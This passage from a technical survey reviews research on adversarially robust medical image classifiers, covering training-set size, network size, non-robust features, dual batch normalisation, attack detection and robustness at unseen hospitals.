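Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same gap between training and test images on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network fit the whole training set even under attack, but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. It was about 87% accurate on clean test images, so it had learned the task but not how to withstand attacks on new images.

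The explanation uses a simple model of data with two classes, where the average image of one class is the negative of the other. Each image is its class average, $\theta$ or $-\theta$, plus independent random noise in every pixel. The values in $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, while the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, can grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, so a single pixel may carry very little information about the class. The classifier flips the sign of the training images from the second class and averages all $n$ images to get an estimate $w$ of $\theta$. It then classifies a new image $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$.

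One training image is enough for a clean error below 1%, because the errors in $w$ mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of pixels. They don't cancel under attack. The attacker moves every pixel against the sign of its weight, so each error in $w$ gives the attack something extra to work with. The errors have a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the attack shifts the score by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The clean score is about $d$. Ignoring constants, the classifier withstands the attack if

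$$\frac{\varepsilon d\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ training images, again ignoring constants, every method produces a classifier with a robust error close to 50%, however much computing power it uses.

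The result depends on the distribution. In their second model, every pixel is either −1 or +1, and one training image is again enough for a low clean error. But here the classifier can first round each pixel to the nearer of the two values, which removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one training image is also enough for a low robust error. As the model predicts, a fixed thresholding layer reduced the number of MNIST images a network needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

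They also trained networks on subsets of three real datasets. In SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) lists other properties that researchers have linked to robustness, including how closely the images of each class cluster together. Adversarial examples tend to occur in regions where there are few images.

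A medical dataset can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one. Adding scans may still help adversarial training after clean accuracy has stopped improving. Slices from the same patient also add less information than the independent images the theory assumes, so a CT or MRI dataset may be effectively smaller than its file count suggests.

The size of the effect in medical images is unknown. Taken literally, the formula implies that colour images of 224 by 224 pixels need about 14 times as many training examples as grey images of 28 by 28, because they have 192 times as many values. But neighbouring pixels in a scan are strongly related, and copying a grey image into three colour channels adds no information, so this ratio is probably far too high. Dataset size also can't be the only limit, since the CT network was the most robust in the comparison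 by Mouton and colleagues but did not have the most data. On large sets of chest X-rays, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant loss of clean AUC, but this also required separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images.

### What could carry over to scans

The experiments with smoothing, saturation, gamma and training-set size all used images of digits, clothing or house numbers, or small photographs. Medical images go through similar transformations, so similar effects are likely, but the following example is a calculation, not a measured result.

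Suppose two soft tissues in a CT scan differ by 10 Hounsfield units. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the difference is 0.125 in a brain window 80 units wide and less than 0.007 in a window 1,500 units wide. An attack with a budget of 4/255 can brighten one tissue and darken the other, closing a gap of up to 0.031, so it could reverse the contrast in the wide window but not in the narrow one. Two hospitals with identical scanners and patients could then get different robust accuracies from the same training recipe if they chose different windows. Part of that difference would come from attack strength, because the same budget covers more Hounsfield units in the wide window.

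Manufacturers' processing of X-rays changes brightness and contrast much as gamma correction does. MRI scans have a nearly black background, like MNIST images, but the diagnosis often depends on faint differences between grey tissues, and in that respect the scans are more like the smoothed digits. A direct test would be to prepare one set of scans in several ways and adversarially train the same network on each version.

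### Texture, large networks and steep loss surfaces

Most research on medical images has examined why undefended networks are so easy to attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) studied fundus images, chest X-rays and skin images with a pre-trained ResNet-50. Iterative attacks nearly always succeeded while changing each pixel by at most one grey level. They contrast this with attacks on everyday photographs, which often need more than eight grey levels. The true gap is probably smaller, because the figure for photographs comes from attacks that had to produce one particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer counted as a success on the medical images.

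The first of their two explanations is texture. They mapped which pixels most influenced the loss and found that in some medical images these pixels covered a much larger area than in everyday photographs. They suggest that rich biological texture draws the network's attention to regions unrelated to the diagnosis, where small changes can still alter the result. They call this only a partial answer, because everyday photographs can have complex textures too.

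Ma and colleagues think the more important explanation is that the networks are too large for the task. Medical images produced much simpler patterns inside ResNet-50 than everyday photographs did. To see how this affects attacks, they changed each image step by step in two directions, one from the network's own gradients and one from the gradients of other networks, and plotted the loss. The loss rose very steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around everyday ones, so a small change to a medical image can raise the loss enough to change the diagnosis. They attribute the steepness to using an overly complex network for a simple task, but they used ResNet-50 throughout and so did not test whether the loss would rise less steeply with a smaller network.

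Rodriguez and colleagues did compare network sizes, and their results support this explanation for undefended networks. Their smallest network had five layers and was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on clean images. Under PGD attacks, it was far more accurate:

| Images | Budget, grey levels | Five-layer network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1 | 88.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin | 0.1 | 92.6% | 43.6% |
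| OCT | 2 | 78.4% | 36.1% |

After adversarial training, the best network size depended on the dataset. An undefended model may therefore be fragile because its network is too large, but excess size doesn't set a general limit on what adversarial training can achieve.

Konz and Mazurowski looked for a cause in the data instead. They calculate label sharpness as the largest value, over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 images, of

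$$\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert}$$

where the labels $y$ are 0 or 1. The value is therefore 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. It was about 2.5 times as high in seven radiology datasets as in four non-medical ones, probably because a small tumour can change the label and leave nearly all of the image the same. They also prove that, with enough training data, the guaranteed minimum for the average perturbation needed to fool a network shrinks in proportion as label sharpness rises.

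Across the eleven datasets, the correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss under FGSM ranged from 0.18 to 0.77, depending on the network and the attack budget. This is limited evidence about differences between modalities, because the correlation would be positive if the medical datasets had sharper labels and were more fragile than the others, even if sharpness predicted nothing among medical datasets. The measure also depends on a single pair of images, so one wrong label or two neighbouring slices with different labels could change it greatly. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so the results do not show whether sharp labels limit the robustness that adversarial training can reach. Label sharpness is closely related to the distance between classes, which explained only part of the variation in the MNIST experiments.

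### Robust and non-robust features in five medical tasks

The most direct medical evidence comes from a 2026 study by Mouton and colleagues, who measured how much diagnostic information is in patterns that an attack can easily change. They call an image pattern a useful feature if it helps predict the class. A useful feature is robust if it still points to the correct class after the worst permitted perturbation, and non-robust if it then points to a different class. A kidney's outline is likely to be robust, while a non-robust feature usually looks like noise to a person.

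To isolate the non-robust features, they used a procedure from earlier work on everyday photographs:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and keep the training images it classifies correctly.
2. Choose a random target class for each image, and use 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make the network predict that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from random weights on these images and labels.
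5. Test the new network on the original, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set would look like normal images with random labels. One kidney might be labeled "liver" and the next "spleen". The visible anatomy doesn't predict these labels, so the new network has to learn from the faint patterns that the attack added. If it then does better than guessing on real images, those patterns must also occur in real images and help predict the true class.

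Non-robust features alone gave better accuracy than guessing in all five modalities. On microscope images of colon tissue, balanced accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it was 81.6%, compared with 50%. Accuracy was also well above chance on OCT, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound. The method assumes that the attack adds only non-robust features. If the attack also left faint traces of robust ones, these figures would be somewhat too high.

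An ordinary network can therefore use non-robust features to make correct predictions. Adversarial training discourages their use, which helps to explain why the defended networks lost up to 12 points of clean accuracy. This loss only roughly measures how much a task depends on non-robust features, because adversarial training may also fail to learn some robust features when there are too few images. The loss can be small even when non-robust features alone give high accuracy, because robust features may carry the same information. On the X-rays, for example, the adversarially trained network reached 83.7%, only 2 points more than the network that had learned from non-robust features.

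Mouton and colleagues repeated the experiments on unaltered images with a budget of 8/255. The robust networks became slightly less accurate. The networks trained on non-robust features improved a little on some datasets and got worse on others, but were still well above chance on all five.

They then tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with ordinary kinds of damage such as blur, random noise, changed contrast and JPEG compression. No attacker chose these changes. Robust networks did best on four of the five datasets. The differences were large for colon tissue and OCT:

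| Images | Ordinary network, unaltered | Ordinary network, damaged | Robust network, unaltered | Robust network, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 88.6% | 24.9% | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OCT | 82.9% | 27.7% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

On damaged OCT images, the ordinary network was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. If these figures held in practice, the robust OCT network would be more accurate overall when more than about 24% of the images were damaged. For colon tissue, the threshold would be about 37%.

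The chest X-ray set was the exception. The robust network was not the best on damaged images, and even the network trained only on non-robust features did well. A pattern that a deliberate attack can easily reverse may therefore still survive blur and noise, which do not target it. How much adversarial training helps with ordinary damage seems to vary between datasets, but one dataset per modality is too few to tell whether X-rays in general behave this way.

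None of the networks were trained on blurred or noisy images, though this is a simpler way to prepare for such damage and might have narrowed the gap. Damage added by software may also be a poor substitute for the real differences between hospitals' images. The unaltered colon images came from another clinical centre, and the robust network was less accurate on them than the ordinary one.

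## The mismatch between clean and adversarial images during training

Many versions of adversarial training mix clean and attacked images. The two sets look the same to a radiologist, but a network can represent them differently, and this mismatch may make the mixture harder to learn from. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues attributed their small gains on MRI and microscopy to such a mismatch, though they did not measure it. Researchers who work with everyday photographs have measured it but disagree about its size and importance.

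An attack of one or two grey levels barely changes an image's pixel statistics. But its effects add up as the network combines many pixels, and the difference between the clean and attacked images can grow from layer to layer. By the last layer, a successfully attacked image of a benign growth must produce features that the network classifies as malignant.

### Batch normalisation step by step

Most research on the mismatch concerns batch normalisation, which ResNets and many other networks use to keep their internal features on a steady scale. A network's features come in channels, each of which records how strongly one pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each position. For every channel, the layer does the following:

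1. It collects the channel's values from all positions in all images of the current batch.
2. It calculates their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. It subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It multiplies the result by a scale $\gamma$ and adds a shift $\beta$, two numbers that the network learns along with its other weights.

For a value $h$, the output is

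$$z = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

At test time a hospital may submit a single image, so there is no batch to average over. The layer therefore uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that it recorded during training.

Suppose that in one channel the clean features have a mean of 0 and the adversarial features a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. An equal mixture has a mean of 1. Its variance is 2, because each group has a variance of 1 and each group's mean lies 1 away from the overall mean. After step 3, the group means are

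$$\frac{0-1}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.71 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2-1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71$$

If each group were normalized with its own statistics, its mean would be 0. The difference matters because the next operation in most networks sets negative values to zero. If the features follow a normal distribution, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only 16% of the clean values remain above zero, compared with 84% of the adversarial ones. The network could learn a shift of 0.71 to bring the clean mean back to 0, but no single shift can centre both groups, and this one would make 98% of the adversarial values positive.

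Putting clean and attacked images in separate batches doesn't solve the problem if both pass through the same layer. Each group then has a mean of 0 during training, but the running averages still blend the two groups. At test time the layer would subtract 1 from the clean features, giving them a mean that never occurred in training.

### The two-distribution hypothesis

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a 152-layer ResNet on equal numbers of clean and attacked images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 20.9% under a 2,000-step PGD attack designed to make the network predict a randomly chosen class. When they removed the clean images from training, accuracy under the same attack rose to 39.2%. This unexpected result led them to suspect batch normalisation.

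They proposed that "clean images and adversarial images are drawn from two different domains", so batch normalisation statistics calculated on a mixture suit neither. To test this, they used dual batch normalisation, which gives the network one set of normalisation layers for clean images and another for adversarial images, with all other weights shared. With the adversarial layers, accuracy under attack was 38.3%, almost as high as when training included no clean images. With the clean layers, clean accuracy was 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% from ordinary training.

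Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used the same design to improve clean accuracy instead of robustness. In each training step, they attacked a clean batch through the adversarial set of layers. They then passed the attacked images through that set and the clean images through the other, added the two losses and updated the shared weights. After training, they discarded the adversarial set. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.5% to 85.2% for a large network, EfficientNet-B7, while the smaller networks in the same family gained at most 0.4 points.

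Xie, Tan and colleagues also trained a smaller network, EfficientNet-B3, on adversarial images alone. Its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training, and further training on clean images raised it to 81.5%. They took this as a sign that clean and adversarial images have different distributions. Accuracy could also have recovered because the extra training let the network return to non-robust features, which help on clean images whether or not the distributions differ.

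### How large is the gap?

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the gap is small. Dual batch normalisation gives each kind of image its own statistics, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and its own learned scale and shift, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues separated these two changes in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the budget applies to both training and testing.

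| Batch normalisation layers | Clean, budget 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, budget 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 88.1 | 7.0 | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| Two full sets, adversarial set on | 82.8 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |
| Two full sets, clean set on | 94.9 | 0.1 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
| Separate scale and shift only, adversarial on | 81.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 23.4 |
| Separate statistics only, adversarial on | 85.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 10.6 |

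At the smaller budget, either change alone gave most of the benefit. At the larger one, separate scales and shifts matched the full method, while separate statistics gave less than half of its robustness. This is awkward for the two-distribution hypothesis, in which the mixed statistics are the problem. (The one-set network at 8/255 scored 49.8% under ten-step PGD but only 7.0% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent robustness was probably gradient masking.)

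Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier measurements. Xie and Yuille had plotted the stored means and variances of the two sets of layers and found large differences. But the two sets had different scales and shifts, which alter the features that reach later layers. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for clean and attacked images, the statistics almost coincided in every layer. A comparison in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) has a similar weakness because it shows different statistics in two networks, one trained on clean images and the other on attacked images, so the weights differ as well as the images.

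In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, random noise of size 16/255 shifted each channel's mean and variance about as much as an attack of the same size, but accuracy was 86.6% with the noise and 0% under the attack. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall, probably because an attack works through a particular combination of changes across channels.

Zhang and colleagues view the mixture as two tasks, classifying clean images and resisting attacks, that compete for the same weights. To test this, they kept a single set of layers and added a penalty for any difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy, much as TRADES does. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, about the same as with two sets, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%. If robustness returned without separating the statistics, mixing them can't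 have been the main obstacle. The arithmetic in the example with means of 0 and 2 is correct, but the gap between those means is much larger than the one they measured. Their measurements come from small photographs, though, and medical images could behave differently.

### Two sets of layers in medical networks

Han and colleagues applied dual batch normalisation to three modalities in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, 3,081 slices from 917 knee MRI scans, and 6,691 lung patches from the CT scans of LUNA16. They generated the adversarial training images using ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.005. For each modality, they compared ordinary training, adversarial training with one set of batch normalisation layers, and adversarial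 training with two sets.

With one set, AUC on unaltered images fell significantly below that of ordinary training for MRI and CT, and the loss was smaller for X-rays. They present these results as curves. With two sets the loss disappeared, according to the figures in the 2020 preprint of the study:

| Images | Finding | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, adversarial training with two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
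| Lung CT | Malignant tumour | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Knee MRI | Healthy ligament | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| | Partial tear | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| | Complete tear | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| Chest X-ray | Average of seven findings | 0.871 | 0.864 |

AUC changed more for individual X-ray findings than it did on average. It rose from 0.798 to 0.853 for an enlarged heart and fell from 0.865 to 0.791 for pneumothorax. Han and colleagues found no significant differences, but they required a p-value below 0.001 and had only 202 X-rays in this test set. Their 95% intervals for an enlarged heart are about 0.03 wide, but an AUC near 0.8 on so few images should have an interval roughly 0.14 wide. The X-ray results are therefore compatible with either no change or a considerable loss.

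Han and colleagues also repeated the X-ray training with 1% and 10% of the images. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax, the network with one set did about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it, while the network with two sets kept improving with more data. Both adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary one on pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the X-rays.

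They then tested the X-ray networks on 22,433 images of 6,187 patients from ChestX-ray8, a collection from another institution. Again, two sets gave a higher AUC than one and came close to ordinary training, though AUC was slightly lower for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. Han and colleagues suggest that differences in pixel intensity between the two collections contributed, as did robust training's need for more data. They report no attack on the external images, so this test measured clean accuracy at a new hospital but not whether the networks remained robust there.

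The two sets of layers seem to create two different models that share most of their weights. Han and colleagues measured how similar the features were in different layers. After adversarial training with one set, the first 35 layers carried nearly the same information, as if the network had become shallower. With two sets, the network showed the same pattern when using the adversarial set, but looked much like an ordinary network when using the clean set. In a smaller experiment on LUNA16 and MNIST, stronger training attacks pushed the adversarial set's scales towards zero but left the clean set's unchanged. A smaller scale weakens any change in a feature, including one made by an attacker. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the learned scales and shifts matter more than the statistics.

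### Choosing a set at test time

Each image must go through one set of layers, with no indication of whether it has been attacked. Xie and Yuille acknowledged this problem and tested each set separately. Xie, Tan and colleagues always used the clean layers because they wanted accuracy on clean images.

Han and colleagues do not state which set produced their AUCs, but it was very probably the clean one. They attribute the restored accuracy to the clean set being free of the smoothing effect of adversarial training. AUC also hardly changed when they raised the training budget from 0.001 to 0.04, which would be surprising if the adversarial set had produced it. On CIFAR-10, the clean set had almost no robustness. If medical networks behave the same way, a hospital can't have the high AUC and the protection at once, because they come from different settings of the network.

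In Zhang and colleagues' results for a budget of 8/255, the adversarial set is about 12 points less accurate on clean images and 46 points more accurate under AutoAttack. It therefore gives higher overall accuracy only if more than about 21% of the images have been attacked, and most hospitals would expect far fewer. But average accuracy may be the wrong measure, because an attacker would choose the images where a wrong diagnosis benefits them most.

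One way to avoid choosing between the clean and adversarial sets of layers at test time is to use the clean set only during training. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) gives clean images their own layers during training, then runs every test image through the layers trained on attacked images. Another way is to add a detector that sends suspicious images to the adversarial set, but an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too.

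### Detection as a measure of mismatch

Detectors are also useful for measuring the mismatch. If clean and attacked images had identical distributions, a detector shown equal numbers of each would be right half the time. The best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1+D}{2}$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For the features with means of 0 and 2, the best detector is right 84% of the time. An actual detector may miss differences that exist, so its accuracy gives only a minimum for $D$.

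In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on the lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI from the group's earlier study. Two were neural networks that examined the image itself. The other three were simpler classifiers that used features from DenseNet-121, one of those two network types. All five were trained on clean images and images attacked with the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. The table gives their percentage accuracy on a mix of clean and PGD images, with the PGD attack at a budget of 0.004.

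| Detector | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 80.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.1 | 75.6 | 93.9 |
| Support vector machine | 92.6 | 74.4 | 83.9 |
| Random forest | 90.6 | 67.1 | 86.9 |

Attacks on MRI were the hardest to detect with ResNet-50, but attacks on mammograms were by far the hardest with any of the three simpler classifiers. Each result is only a minimum for the mismatch, so the best detector for each modality is the most informative. The best detectors reached 100% on CT and mammograms and 93.9% on MRI. The mismatch therefore appears slightly smaller on MRI than on CT and mammograms, the opposite of what Abd El-Aziz and colleagues proposed for their own MRI scans.

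### Does a larger mismatch mean a smaller gain?

Joel and colleagues also adversarially trained a network for each of these datasets, using batches that were half clean and half attacked. They tested each network on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with the basic iterative method at 0.004. The recovery share here is based on accuracy on that mix instead of accuracy under attack.

| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
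|---|---|---|---|
| Best detection accuracy (PGD) | 100% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Undefended, clean images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 92.4% |
| Undefended, mix | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarially trained, mix | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Gain | 25 points | 16 points | 38 points |
| Recovery share | 101% | 63% | 89% |

Detectability did not predict the benefit of adversarial training in these datasets. Attacks on MRI were the hardest to detect and MRI gained the most, as the hypothesis predicts, but the undefended MRI network was much more accurate on clean images and so had more to recover. CT had the highest recovery share, even though detection of attacks on CT was perfect. Attacks on mammograms were just as easy to detect, yet the recovery shares for CT and mammograms differ by 38 percentage points. In the group's earlier test, which used only PGD images, MRI recovered slightly more than CT.

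Other differences between the three datasets, including their diagnostic tasks, may hide a real effect. Two of the detection scores are at the maximum, so they can't show whether the mismatch is larger on CT or on mammograms. The mammogram network had the weakest training settings in the earlier study, which could explain its low recovery share if the group reused those settings.

A more basic difficulty is that the detectors were applied to the images directly or to another network's features, so they did not measure the mismatch inside the networks that Joel and colleagues trained. The diagnostic networks were VGG16s, which in their standard form have no batch normalisation, so mixed statistics could not have harmed their training. The same is true of Abd El-Aziz and colleagues' networks. If a mismatch limited the gains in either study, it must have done so in some other way, perhaps through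 competition between two tasks.

Ma and colleagues detected attacks on medical images with high accuracy by applying simple classifiers to a network's internal features, according to Joel and colleagues. In a two-dimensional plot of those features, a straight line could almost separate clean from attacked medical images, while attacked everyday photographs stayed much closer to clean ones. The medical networks were also easier to fool. Larger shifts in the features could explain both findings, since they make an attack more likely to change the diagnosis and easier to detect. If so, detectability may reflect how strongly the attack affected an undefended network, and it could differ after adversarial training, which changes the network.

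### What changes in the image itself

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (June 2026), Balli and colleagues looked for the mismatch in the images instead of the features. They calculated 93 standard measures of brightness and texture for 723 CT images of a plastic test object and for the attacked versions of those images. They then looked for measures that changed differently in successful and unsuccessful attacks.

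Most measures hardly changed. Cluster shade, which describes whether pairs of neighbouring pixels tend to be brighter or darker than average, changed the most. It rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the model's confidence score and by about 20% in successful Carlini–Wagner attacks. Attacks on the model's estimate of an object's position barely affected cluster shade, but successful FGSM attacks of this kind lowered measures based on patches of uniform grey by about 17%.

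These results support the idea that attacks alter fine texture but not overall brightness. However, the percentages may exaggerate the change, because cluster shade can be close to zero in an evenly grey image, where a tiny absolute change is a large percentage. Balli and colleagues also selected measures using a threshold of a 3% difference between successful and unsuccessful attacks, which some of the 93 measures could have passed by chance. The analysis covers one modality and no patients, so it can't be used to rank modalities, but other researchers could repeat it on MRI or microscopy. This model's performance held up when it trained on clean and attacked images together, so the texture changes did not stop it from learning from both.

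### The benefit of separate layers in each modality

Han and colleagues looked more directly for harm from mixing by comparing saliency maps from networks with one and two sets of layers in each modality. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Six radiologists rated maps for 100 images per modality, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (a clear match).

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, one set | Adversarial training, two sets |
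|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

On MRI, adversarial training barely improved the maps until the clean and adversarial images had separate layers. On CT, separate layers raised the maps' rating by only 0.18. Mixing the two kinds of image may therefore have done more harm on the knee MRI scans than on the lung CT patches. But the ratings measure how sensible the maps look to a radiologist, and a network can have better maps without being more robust. The MRI dataset was also the smallest of the three, although size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since separate layers helped more on the very large X-ray dataset than on CT.

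## Defended models on data from other hospitals and datasets

Hospitals usually run a classifier on images from scanners and patients that were not in its training data. Adversarial training may protect the classifier less at a new hospital, even if its diagnoses on clean images stay accurate. In one test with tissue images, a defended network was 83% accurate under attack at the four hospitals that supplied its training data and 61% accurate at a fifth, although its accuracy on clean images fell by only 4 percentage points. Other medical evidence is less direct. For example, Han and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on another institution's images but reported only clean results there.

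### Leaving one domain out

The tissue test comes from Alhamoud and colleagues, who ran the same experiment on five datasets. For each dataset, they trained a network on all the domains (such as hospitals or picture styles) except one, then attacked it on the one left out. They chose the final version of each network using only its results on held-back images from the training domains.

All the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on everyday photographs. Those in the table were then trained on clean images and five-step PGD images, weighted equally. The perturbation budget was 2/255 in training and testing. "Familiar" means new images from the training domains.

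| Dataset | What differs between domains | Clean accuracy, familiar → unseen | AutoAttack accuracy, familiar → unseen | Share of clean accuracy kept, familiar → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
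| TerraIncognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
| CAMELYON17 | Hospital | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of models without adversarial training to below 2% on both familiar and unseen domains in all five datasets. Some of the protection from adversarial training therefore carried over to unseen domains in every dataset, though very little did in TerraIncognita.

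The last column separates two reasons why robust accuracy can fall. On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, the networks kept almost as large a share of their clean accuracy under attack on unseen domains as on familiar ones. Their robust accuracy fell by 12 to 19 points mainly because they misclassified more images even without an attack. On TerraIncognita, clean accuracy fell sharply, and the attack also caused the networks to misclassify about six in seven of the images they had still classified correctly.

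Alhamoud and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES. At a budget of 2/255, these were more robust than the PGD-trained networks on both familiar and unseen domains in all five datasets. At 4/255, the method that was more robust on familiar domains was also more robust on unseen domains in three of the four non-medical datasets. The exception was OfficeHome, where the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. A developer choosing between two defences can therefore reasonably pick the one that does better on their own data.

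Robustness on familiar data is a poor guide to robustness on new data. The OfficeHome and TerraIncognita networks had almost the same robust accuracy on familiar domains (52.3% and 52.9%), but 34.0% and 4.0% on unseen domains.

### Four hospitals and a fifth

CAMELYON17 consists of small microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether an image contains a tumour. The hospitals' images differ in staining and scanner. An ordinary network's accuracy on clean images was 97.5% at the four training hospitals and 93.6% at the fifth, so the change of hospital had only a mild effect on standard accuracy.

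The adversarially trained network lost the same 3.9 points of clean accuracy but 22.3 points of robust accuracy. With TRADES, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.5% and robust accuracy from 85.9% to 67.6%. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have seen almost no sign of the loss in robustness. In PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, by contrast, clean and robust accuracy fell by similar amounts.

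The loss looks worse after allowing for guessing, which scores about 50% because the standard version of the dataset has about as many images with tumours as without. Counting only the points above 50%, the PGD-trained network kept 74% of its clean accuracy under attack at the training hospitals and 27% (11 of 41 points) at the fifth hospital. For the TRADES network, the share fell from 82% to 43%.

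A likely explanation is that clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary an image falls, while robust accuracy also depends on how far the image is from that boundary. Suppose the network scores a tumour image from a training hospital 5 points above the threshold. An attack that can lower the score by 3 leaves it above the threshold, so the network still detects the tumour. If a different stain lowers the same tissue's score to 2 points above the threshold, the network detects the tumour in the clean image, but the same attack can make the network miss it.

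Alhamoud and colleagues describe the results as promising and suggest that clean accuracy held up because pixel perturbations resemble the differences between hospitals. But the ordinary network's accuracy held up just as well without training on perturbations, so the resemblance isn't needed to explain the result.

The fall of 18 to 22 points is much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points at the unseen hospital. However, the result covers only one new hospital, and the TerraIncognita figures show how much performance can fall after a single change of location. AutoAttack may also have been too weak, since one of its attacks needs more than two classes. The TRADES network scored 67.6% under AutoAttack at the fifth hospital and 66.3% under plain PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack and give the lower score. The difference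 is within the variation between runs, but it provides no evidence that AutoAttack caused errors that PGD had missed.

### Does visual similarity predict the loss?

Alhamoud and colleagues tried to predict how much robustness a model will lose on new data by measuring how different the new images look from the training images. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images, and R-FID, a variant meant to be more stable. Both are zero for identical sets and grow as the sets become less alike.

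For this test they measured certified robustness, which comes with a guarantee, instead of accuracy under a particular attack. The method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the top class wins a share $p_A$ of the copies and the runner-up a share $p_B$, no change with an L2 norm smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

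can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a class that wins 90% of the copies against 10% for the runner-up has a guaranteed radius of 0.64. Related formulas cover rotation, scaling and shifts of the image.

Alhamoud and colleagues held out each of the four PACS domains in turn. Photographs were the least similar to the other three domains by both measures (FID 34.3, R-FID 87.7). Yet certified robustness carried over best to photographs, and for image shifts, the average certified radius was larger on photographs than on the training domains. They concluded that visual similarity does not predict how well robustness generalises.

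Four domains are little evidence for a general rule, and the photographs may be a special case. If these networks started from the same weights as the adversarially trained ones, they had trained on more than a million everyday photographs before PACS. FID compared the photographs only with the paintings, cartoons and sketches used in the later training. Distance from all of a network's training images, including those earlier photographs, might predict transfer better. These networks also trained on randomly altered images, not adversarial ones, so the finding may not apply to adversarial training.

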